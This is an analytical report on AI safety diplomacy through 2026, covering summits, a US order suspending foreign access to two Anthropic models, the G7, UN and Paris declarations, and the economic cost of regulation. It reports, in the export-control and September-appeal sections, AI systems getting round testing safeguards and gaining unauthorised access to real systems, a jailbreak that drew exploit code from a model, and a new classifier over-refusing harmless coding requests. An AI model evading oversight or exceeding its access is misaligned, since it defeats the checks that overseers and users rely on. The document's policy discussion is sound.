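At the World Economic Forum in Davos, a month before the summit, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, gave secondary AI powers language for their concerns. He said that the world was going through "a rupture, not a transition", that great powers were using trade and supply chains as weapons, and that countries like Canada had to act together "because if we're not at the table, we're on the menu" (transcript in Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*).

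He said very little about AI. He listed it among the sectors where Canada was speeding up investment, and said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (the giant cloud companies). This is an argument about sovereignty, and he did not mention safety or testing.

Carney's broader warning that countries negotiating alone with a hegemon end up competing "to be the most accommodating" does bear on safety diplomacy. The same could easily happen with AI rules, since governments hoping for the same American data centres each have a reason to offer lighter regulation. They could resist that pressure more easily together. Carney did not draw this conclusion himself.

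Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* that the Indian government took up his language and "resolutely championed" middle powers. Donald Trump's recent threat to take Greenland by force gave delegates fresh reason to listen. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital running on AI needs access to its "turn-on and turn-off button". He was worried that a foreign supplier could cut off the service. Someone worried about losing control of AI would want the same button, but there is little sign that anyone in New Delhi made the connection.

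The results did not match the rhetoric. India's most concrete diplomatic gains that week were its bilateral declaration with the United States and its membership in Pax Silica, both close to the one-to-one bargaining Carney had warned about. Nolan found that people who had hoped for a real coalition of middle powers were enthusiastic about the conversations but disappointed by the lack of progress.

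Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought the problem was a lack of leverage. He told Perrigo that companies build frontier systems almost entirely in the United States and to some extent in China, so "there isn't any forcing function" for a global conversation. This is probably too pessimistic, given how much the American industry depends on European, Japanese and South Korean suppliers. Singh and colleagues recommend that India seek the same kind of leverage by becoming hard to replace in packaging and testing processors, instead of trying to build everything itself. But leverage helps safety diplomacy only if governments want to use it for safety, and in New Delhi they were talking about access and independence.

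### Objections and achievements

Amba Kak, who co-leads the AI Now Institute, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". She thought the American signature showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". The evidence supports her on the content, since the signatories asked companies for nothing they would resist. It is less clear that industry wrote the agenda, since many governments and many of AI's critics had their own reasons for wanting cheaper access to AI.

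Alanoca and Okolo describe a summit that was open to the public but kept civil society at the edge. Its dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, said the organisers had excluded civil society groups from the main discussions on the day the technology executives spoke. She was speaking on the only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The technology lawyer Mishi Choudhary told Perrigo she was still waiting for a discussion of job losses, a fair complaint in a country with a huge software workforce. Critics writing in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* argued that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". Some of the campaigners who had attacked Bletchley in 2023 as too narrow were also unhappy with what had replaced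 it.

Defenders of the summit had a good case on participation. Estimates of attendance range from 300,000 to 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris, and at least 20 heads of state and government came. However, NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reported complaints that fewer policymakers attended than at earlier summits. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the auditing company Humane Intelligence, liked the tagline, "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and said no credible AI summit in the West would have used it. Singh and colleagues think India showed that a developing country can set the terms of a major technology negotiation and still win the support of both Washington and Beijing.

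That is an achievement, and neither Seoul nor Paris managed it, though Bletchley did with a text that warned of catastrophic harm. The New Delhi agreement drew broad support in large part because each government had to accept so little.

### Where people discussed safety

The summit's programme covered safety, although its declaration did not. The organisers held a track on international AI safety coordination. In its closing session, ministers and safety experts discussed how developing countries could help write safety standards instead of just receiving them, according to the National e-Governance Division's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026). Yoshua Bengio presented the new *International AI Safety Report*. An OECD panel discussed a second version of the reporting questionnaire for the G7's Hiroshima AI Process.

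AI Safety Connect, which brings officials and researchers together to discuss AI governance, also held a closed-door briefing where speakers argued that safety mechanisms must grow at least as fast as the technology (CIOL, *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Research organisations from South Africa, India and Brazil planned to launch a Global South Research Network on AI Safety. Rachel Adams, who leads the South African organisation, thought that mainstream safety discussions had made too little use of expertise from poorer countries. If the network lasts, it would answer one of the better criticisms of Bletchley while keeping the focus on safety.

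Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, had worried before the summit that its seven themes would dilute what Britain started. Velasco and her co-authors had proposed that a small group of leading countries and companies handle advanced AI while a wider forum dealt with its public uses. Bletchley and Seoul resembled the small group and New Delhi resembled the wider forum, but nobody had set up both together. One governance expert told Transformer that keeping the series going, with another summit due in Geneva in 2027, was valuable in itself. If something bad happened around 2029 and governments all agreed that they needed to meet, he said, they would be grateful that the summits still existed.

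## June to December 2026: restricted access to American models and new calls for oversight

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Less than four months earlier, Michael Kratsios had told governments in New Delhi that they could have "real AI sovereignty" by building on American technology.

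### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department sent the order under export-control law, which can treat a foreign national's use of controlled technology as an export even inside an American office. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The order could therefore apply to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco as well as a bank in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The Next Web's *G7 leaders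 weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described it as apparently the first export control on particular AI models, rather than on the chips that run them.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code.

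Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. It also reported that CAISI, the American government's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong, but the company is the only source for this finding.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick said his officials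 had been working to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

The administration's feud with Anthropic may have made the order harsher but doesn't fully explain it, since Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

The episode worried other governments even after it ended. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department in effect required licences for two models, without publishing its reasons.

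Foreign testers had no say in the withdrawal of access. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. When access returned, Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass their safeguards, and computing power for official testing. The announcement included no similar promises to other governments.

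### From growth to dependence

Arthur Mensch had warned in New Delhi about who controls the off switch, and the June order made that risk real. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a Brussels think tank, said the order showed that Europe, Canada and others "can be put in an extremely vulnerable position", the Associated Press reported in Newsday (2026).

Concern about dependence predated the order. The European Commission had presented a package on technological sovereignty earlier in June. Mark Carney had raised the concern at Davos, and it shaped Canada's AI strategy, published the same month as the order. Bitter (2026) seems right to say, in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, that the order accelerated an existing push for sovereignty.

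The argument ministers could most easily make changed. In Paris in 2025, Macron had mostly talked about attracting investment and catching up in a race. In June 2026, he talked about whether allies would be allowed to use the best models at all. A country can gain jobs and data centres from American companies and still lose access to their models overnight, so attracting more American investment no longer looked sufficient.

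But the remedies were often the same. Macron promised more money for French AI companies in case international cooperation broke down. Bitter lists several programmes as evidence that G7 members are reducing their dependence on the United States, but one of them, the EU's InvestAI, dates from February 2025, so it can't be a response to the June order. Governments were partly giving a new reason for industrial policy they already wanted.

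Dependence also didn't make governments more cautious about AI, at least at first. Their most urgent request was to get the models back.

### The G7 at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. At the opening dinner, representatives of several member countries raised with Lutnick the idea of a "trusted partners" scheme that would let allied countries or companies use the most advanced American models. They argued that it would help them build better cyber-defences, especially against China. The Next Web's sources described the talks as exploratory, and nobody had agreed to anything.

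The proposal was about who should have access to powerful models. Giving more people access to Fable 5 was an odd solution if Lutnick's department was right that it was dangerous, although allied security agencies would have been a fairly safe place to start. If the department was wrong, no special scheme was needed. The allies were asking to join the American system of control rather than for an independent check on it.

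On the last day the leaders had lunch with AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The heads of France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs, Italy's Domyn, Japan's Sakana AI and Britain's Synthesia also attended. Bitter sees the fact that every G7 member had at least one company there as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

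Macron said afterwards that it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist". He had urged Trump not to keep the best AI for the United States, and warned that American AI firms could lose value if their government could turn off access like a light. Altman called for an international forum to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the Associated Press that "the consensus was we need something". He also made a competitiveness argument from which his company would benefit, advising the leaders that democracies should produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable, so that China would not hold second place.

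According to Bitter, the G7 leaders agreed to share data, carry out impartial evaluations and develop common standards for assessing AI models. They also asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate" because of recent developments in frontier AI. This went further than the Kananaskis summit a year earlier, when they wrote nothing about frontier models or testing. But in 2026 they did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's code for advanced developers, although their ministers had updated its reporting system in May, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

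Macron said he expected progress on access within weeks. Access returned on 1 July, but only because Washington had settled with Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues summarise a 23 July discussion among experts and officials, some of whom said that many of America's partners were still seeking reassurance that they could keep using frontier models.

Meanwhile, several of those partners had moved closer to Washington. The State Department held a summit of Pax Silica, its alliance on chip and AI supply chains, on 25 and 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force. Ten new members joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, and 34 countries signed a joint statement with the United States supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. A government that fears being cut off may try to build its own models, but that takes longer than improving relations with the supplier.

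### The UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The General Assembly had created it to follow up a commitment governments made in 2024, and all 193 member states could take part, along with companies, campaigners and researchers. Participants discussed the opportunities of AI, the divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight.

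Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the consultation beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. This suggests that the New Delhi agenda reflected what many governments wanted, not just India. However, most UN members are developing countries, so the result is weak evidence of what Britain, France or Japan wanted.

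UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned against letting AI "vibe-code" humanity's future. He also called for common baselines for frontier systems, according to a UN transcript of a co-chair's remarks the next day. The European Commission's representative, Roberto Viola, spoke against a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who emphasised adoption and economic growth.

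The UN's new 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also presented its first report. The panel estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

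Some participants in the July 23 discussion saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. China was building its own alternative. In July, twenty-nine countries, none of them Western, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

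### The September call for control

On 21 September, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a short appeal on frontier AI. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text. The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They asked for three things:

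- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

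The September signatories asked for mandatory testing, which went well beyond anything in the Bletchley or Seoul declarations. Participants at Bletchley had only discussed a required check before release. The signatories did not say who would make testing mandatory, and they did not define the capability thresholds, which ministers had already failed to produce for the 2025 Paris summit.

Støre and his allies seem to have formed the group quickly. According to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), Støre texted Carney an invitation, and Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in". Carney had separately proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and constraints. Støre attributed the urgency partly to American policy, saying he heard Trump say that "the only thing that matters is beating China".

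The first list of signatories had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. A 21st country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The secondary AI powers on the list included Canada, Germany, Australia, Singapore, Spain, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan also signed, so the appeal was not only Western. Germany signed although a previous German government had argued in November 2023 for voluntary codes instead of binding rules for such models.

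Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China did not join, and South Korea was not on the first list of signatories. So none of the four countries that had hosted an AI summit was an original signatory.

These absences probably had different causes. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency, and he may have wanted to keep his own plan separate. France had pushed for the UN Security Council to take up AI and would soon launch its own text. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" in his General Assembly speech on 22 September, so that everyone would benefit from AI in areas such as health care and social security. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) found that many governments outside the West wanted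 access to AI as well as a say in the rules. Pakistan supported slowing down frontier AI, but warned that this "must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

That warning is fair after June, when a security measure in practice kept foreigners away from the best models. The September signatories tried to address it by asking for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access between countries, but they did not explain how to do this. An international institution that could verify the safety of models might help, because Washington would find it harder to justify a nationality-based ban on a model that independent testers had cleared.

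Two days after the appeal, the Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio named three main threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the week's calls but wanted practical solutions (Aguirre, *Statement*, 2026).

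### Macron's second Paris declaration

On 9 November, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, for a meeting entirely about AI safety, and launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The statement signed at the summit he hosted in Paris in February 2025 had one short paragraph on safety.

In the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Élysée, the signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. They named cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as the main concerns. They agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and saw a role for the Network of safety institutes in making results easier to compare. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers promised to be able to shut down models within their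 control, including during training and internal use.

The promises to shut down models are weaker than they look. In Seoul, companies had said when they would hold a model back, but in Paris they promised to have an off switch without saying when they would use it. They would support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". They also promised to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, which means little in a country like Britain that has no binding standards for frontier models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth.

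Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries as signatories: France, Britain, Japan, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Early reports, the day before the list was published, had named six. The companies that signed included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral. Mistral had once lobbied against binding rules for foundation models. Google and Meta did not sign. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

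Britain's signature was significant because Britain had made the same choice as the United States at all four AI summits, and this time it signed a text that the United States did not. Britain may have found this easier because the text was voluntary and the United States had joined the meeting, but the text it refused to sign in 2025 was also voluntary.

The signatories still made an economic argument. They said they wanted to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption" and called reliable AI a driver of economic progress. Much of the French case for safety now resembled the argument about trust in Canada's June strategy.

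### The San Francisco supply-chain accord

Less than a week after the Paris meeting, the United States and several partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, a security agreement that is part of Pax Silica. It commits them to protecting the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI, including chips, software, materials, know-how, ports, energy supplies and communications.

Ten countries signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The State Department's list, reproduced in Sputnik's *美国与其他九个国家签署保护人工智能技术的宣言* (2026), names the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state responsible, said Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and other European countries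 would sign the following week, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24.

The United States and nine other countries signed an agreement on AI security shortly before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping. They were worried that adversaries could gain a military or intelligence advantage by stealing or illegally acquiring sensitive AI technology. The agreement sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

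As that headline shows, people now use the phrase "AI security" loosely. In Paris it meant protecting the public from dangerous models, while in San Francisco it meant protecting the models and their supply chains from China. The two aims can support each other, since a stolen model loses the safeguards its developer put around it. But the San Francisco signatories also made themselves more dependent on a supply chain led by the United States, which had cut off their access to American models in June.

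The published lists show how differently the secondary AI powers behaved during the autumn:

| Country or bloc | September call | Paris Call | San Francisco Declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Expected |
| Germany | Yes | No | Expected |
| Australia | Yes | No | Yes |
| Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
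| European Commission | Yes | No | No |
| France | No | Yes | No |
| Britain | No | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| South Korea | Not on the first list | No | Yes |

All of them signed at least one text, and most signed at least one on safety. India and South Korea, which hosted two of the four summits, signed only the supply chain agreement. Signatures are an imperfect guide to domestic law, since South Korea has binding safety duties for large models and India has none.

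### A partial return of safety diplomacy

Safety diplomacy returned in the autumn of 2026, at least in content. Governments again discussed loss of control, dangerous capabilities and testing before release, subjects they had almost entirely dropped from the Paris and New Delhi summit texts. Some asked for an international institution with more authority than anything proposed in the Bletchley declaration.

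The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, but neither signed the September call or the Paris Call. Almost all frontier models come from those two countries. The new commitments are also voluntary.

The American order in June probably contributed less to the return of calls for oversight than the timing suggests. The September signatories cited AI systems that had escaped controls and broken into real systems, and did not mention the suspension of Fable 5. In the weeks after the order, allies had mostly asked for access. But the order did show governments that Washington was making decisions about the most powerful models without them. That gave them a reason to want international oversight even if they were not especially worried about catastrophe. It also gave them a reason to want their own models, and to stay close to the United States until they had them.

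### Geneva, the G20 and two tracks

Switzerland will host the next summit in the series on 21 and 22 June 2027, at the same Geneva conference centre as the UN Dialogue. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications has set two priorities, which it describes as complementary: using AI to increase prosperity for all, and encouraging trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. The "Road to Geneva" preparatory events will be open to governments, companies, researchers and campaigners.

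The Swiss hosts have put the word "safe" back among their main priorities, where it was missing in New Delhi. But they published these plans in August, before the autumn appeals, and deliberately left the framework open, so Geneva could give severe risks serious attention or only a single session. Gianotti knows how governments that compete elsewhere can run a scientific institution together, which would be useful if they took up the September proposal for an international body.

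One way to avoid choosing between the priorities is the two-track plan that Lucia Velasco of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative and her co-authors proposed before New Delhi. A small group could discuss sensitive test results and negotiate detailed commitments on advanced AI. A wider forum could give developing countries what most of them asked for before the UN Dialogue, and neither group would have to weaken its text to suit the other.

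By late 2026 governments had created something like both tracks, but separately. The UN Dialogue is a broad forum, and the Paris group is a small one that includes several leading companies. However, the Paris group is missing the two countries that matter most, and the Oxford plan doesn't work very well without them. As Pakistan pointed out, countries outside the small group would also have to accept its decisions about technology they depend on. The G7 allies had to accept decisions of this kind in June.

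Britain, which will chair the G20 in 2027, wants to take international standards for AI there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's members include the United States, China, India, Brazil, South Africa and most of the larger secondary AI powers, so it could bring in the governments missing from Paris. But it works by consensus, so any member could weaken the text. Amodei's idea of a narrow agreement on biological weapons might survive that process better than mandatory testing would.

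Burnham also wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law, so if the G20 talks stall, Britain's rules for frontier developers could stall too.

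## Does safety cost a country competitiveness?

In 2025 Evan Solomon feared that AI laws would slow Canada's growth. A year later the British Treasury argued that managing AI risks encourages investors. Both claims could be true, because governments use the word "safety" for at least three kinds of measure, and different people pay for each.

| Kind of measure | Examples | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
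| State testing | The British, Canadian and Singaporean institutes | Taxpayers, plus some staff time from developers |
| Duties on frontier developers | EU rules for models with systemic risk; South Korean rules for the largest models | A few large companies, most of them American |
| General product rules | EU high-risk rules for hiring software, credit checks and medical devices | Any company that builds or uses such a system, however small |

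### The case that it does

Small firms have the strongest complaint, because a company with 30 employees must read the same law as one with 30,000 but has far fewer sales to cover the cost. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), collected examples while the EU was negotiating the digital omnibus. A mid-sized industrial company told the association that it had spent "enormous resources" on staff and consultants without improving its product. A small legal-technology company said the relevant rules ran to about a thousand pages. The association is a lobby group and chose its own examples, but Mario Draghi had made the same point about compliance costs in 2024.

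Investors can also go elsewhere. A fund choosing between a start-up in Berlin and one in Boston will count legal uncertainty against the Berlin one. Macron and Starmer both built growth plans around foreign investment, so their governments had a lot to lose if investors stayed away.

Critics of safety rules also argue that a secondary power gets little safety in return. Almost all frontier models come from American and Chinese companies. If France makes its own developers slow down and those companies carry on, France loses growth and the danger to French people hardly changes. Solomon made a similar argument against Canada acting alone.

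The arguments about small firms and futility largely apply to different rules. The burden on small firms comes mainly from product rules, which benefit the country that adopts them even if other countries don't follow. A French patient is better off with a reliable medical device whatever Chinese companies do. The futility argument applies to frontier models, where few small firms have any duties. Combining the two arguments makes it seem that the same rules both burden small firms and achieve little when one country acts alone, which is not a fair description of either set.

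### The case that it does not

Supporters of safety measures usually argue that they build public trust in AI. Wired-Gov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) claims that countries like Britain and Canada cannot win a race to build ever larger models but can win the race to use them. It argues that models close to the most advanced are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, but people have to accept the technology first, so safety becomes a condition for growth. Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government, made a similar claim when he opened a UN-backed conference in Geneva in July, saying that responsible innovation and technological progress "reinforce one another" (Rösti (2026), in *AI for Good Global Summit 2026*).

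Skill in testing may itself also be an asset. Shortly after the Paris summit, RUSI published a suggestion that Britain and the EU could form a "risk management bloc" and present themselves as "safe AI champions".

The last argument is that frontier duties fall on very few companies. In December 2023 The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted only two companies with models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the threshold the EU later adopted. By early 2025 about 30 models had crossed it, according to a count cited in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Many of those models share a developer, but unless regulators raise the threshold, it will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so it should apply to few companies for longer.

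American developers also face some of the same duties at home. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and fines them up to $1 million each time they violate one (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). A European duty to write and follow such a framework therefore puts European developers at less of a disadvantage than it would if the United States had no rules.

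### What happened when Europe regulated data

The best evidence that rules drive investors away comes from privacy law. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, became enforceable in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied venture deals from January 2014 to April 2019, and INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) summarises their results. Monthly deals for EU start-ups fell by 26.1% relative to those for American start-ups. The fall was about 31% for start-ups that depended heavily on data and 30.3% for those up to three years old.

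A second study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), separated investors by where they were based. It compared the change in the EU after May 2018 with the change in the United States over the same months, which removes anything that affected both places equally, such as a worldwide investment boom. Monthly EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.63%, and the amounts invested fell by 13.15%. Deals by EU investors fell by 12.98% and their amounts by 4.50%, but neither fall was statistically significant. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), using data on 97,717 deals, estimated the loss of American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and found that the pullback eased over time.

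The method assumes that European and American investment would have moved in parallel without the GDPR. That is debatable, because the United States cut its corporate tax rate at the start of 2018, which may have made American start-ups more attractive. Still, the fall was largest among young and data-heavy companies, where the GDPR mattered most, and a tax cut does not obviously explain that pattern.

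Jia and colleagues blame uncertainty as much as cost. Start-ups did not know which practices would satisfy the GDPR, and many waited to see what the large platforms would do. Some platforms announced their plans only around the day the law took effect and later changed them. The EU's high-risk AI rules were heading for the same problem because the technical standards were late. The GDPR evidence therefore supports waiting for standards, even for those who want strict rules.

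The GDPR studies are a poor guide to the other kinds of safety measure. The GDPR applies to any company that handles Europeans' personal data, while duties on frontier developers apply to companies that raise billions and can afford lawyers. The studies have no bearing on state testing. They also count only the investment Europe lost, not the value of the privacy it gained.

### French firms with 49 employees

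French companies take on a set of labour duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a health and safety committee and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, uses this threshold to measure how regulation affects innovation. Aghion also helped lead France's AI Commission.

They found a sharp dip in the share of innovative firms just below 50 employees. Because the dip could have other causes, they also looked at how firms responded to growing demand in their export markets, which a single French firm cannot control. Growing demand normally leads firms to innovate more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less, presumably because expanding would have brought them under the rules.

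By their estimate, the rules work like a tax of about 2.6% on profits. They reduce welfare by at least 2.2% and innovation across the economy by 5.7%, which lowers annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The losses were confined to incremental inventions, and the most original patents did not decline. Firms that decided to grow past the threshold anyway had a reason to aim for major inventions.

This is good evidence that a legal threshold can discourage firms from growing. The EU has extended the concessions in its AI rules from small firms to somewhat larger ones, which has probably moved this effect to bigger companies instead of removing it. A developer could also stop training just short of a computing threshold, though a company trying to build a leading model has little reason to.

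The percentages themselves do not apply to AI. Labour duties cover every firm above a certain size for as long as it stays above that size, whereas an AI safety duty may cover only one product or model. The study also counts only the costs of the labour rules, leaving out whatever workers gain from a health and safety committee.

### Estimates of the AI Act's costs

The most quoted number about the AI Act, 17%, comes from a study that the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners carried out in 2020 for the European Commission. The Center for Data Innovation then used the study to claim that the Act would cost the EU economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost a fifth (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*).

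CEPS objected publicly, and its *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the €31 billion probably came from multiplying 17% by an upper estimate of all AI investment. CEPS's own study had assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would count as high-risk, which alone brings the total down to roughly €3 billion. The 17% also applied only to companies that were doing none of what the law required, and most already do some of it, such as checking that their systems are accurate.

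The Center for Data Innovation also claimed that a small firm with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. CEPS had estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year for maintenance. It suspected that the Center had added a year's maintenance to the top estimate. A firm that already has such a system pays much less, and does not need a new one for each product. CEPS accepted that these were significant sums for small companies.

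Even so, the higher figures are still cited. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) quotes both the 17% and the €400,000. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, puts the initial cost for a 50-person company with a high-risk tool at €320,000 to €600,000, with up to €150,000 a year after that. All of these figures are forecasts. Most high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure their actual cost.

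The estimates for frontier duties are far lower. The Future Society priced the strictest version then under negotiation, the European Parliament's draft:

| Size of model (training operations) | Investment to build it | Extra cost of the rules | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | About €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁶ | €2 billion | About €1.4 million | 0.07% |

The extra cost covers five people testing the model for at least three months, an outside evaluation, and documentation. It less than doubles when the investment grows more than thirtyfold, so the burden is greatest for smaller developers, such as a European company trying to catch up. Even for them, it was just over 1% of the investment.

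The Future Society wrote the analysis to argue for stricter rules in the last weeks of the negotiations, but its assumptions were fairly cautious. For example, it used San Francisco salaries and assumed the first outside evaluation would fail. It leaves out the cost of acting on evaluation results. A developer that finds a dangerous capability may have to delay the release or make the product worse. When Anthropic strengthened Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, the model also refused harmless coding requests more often. For a company in a close race, a month's delay would probably cost far more than all the paperwork.

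The Commission expects the omnibus to save businesses up to €1 billion a year, according to KIBV. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls such figures simplistic and one-sided, and warns that looser rules could entrench the foreign companies that already dominate Europe's digital markets. That would hurt Europe's sovereignty and arguably its competitiveness.

### Does trust lead to adoption?

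Polls seem to support the argument that safety helps growth. In a representative survey of more than 2,300 Australians by the Tech Policy Design Institute, 70% said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place (Lagonsin 2026, *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide*). Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* reports that 72% of respondents to a 2024 British survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up ten percentage points from 2022–23.

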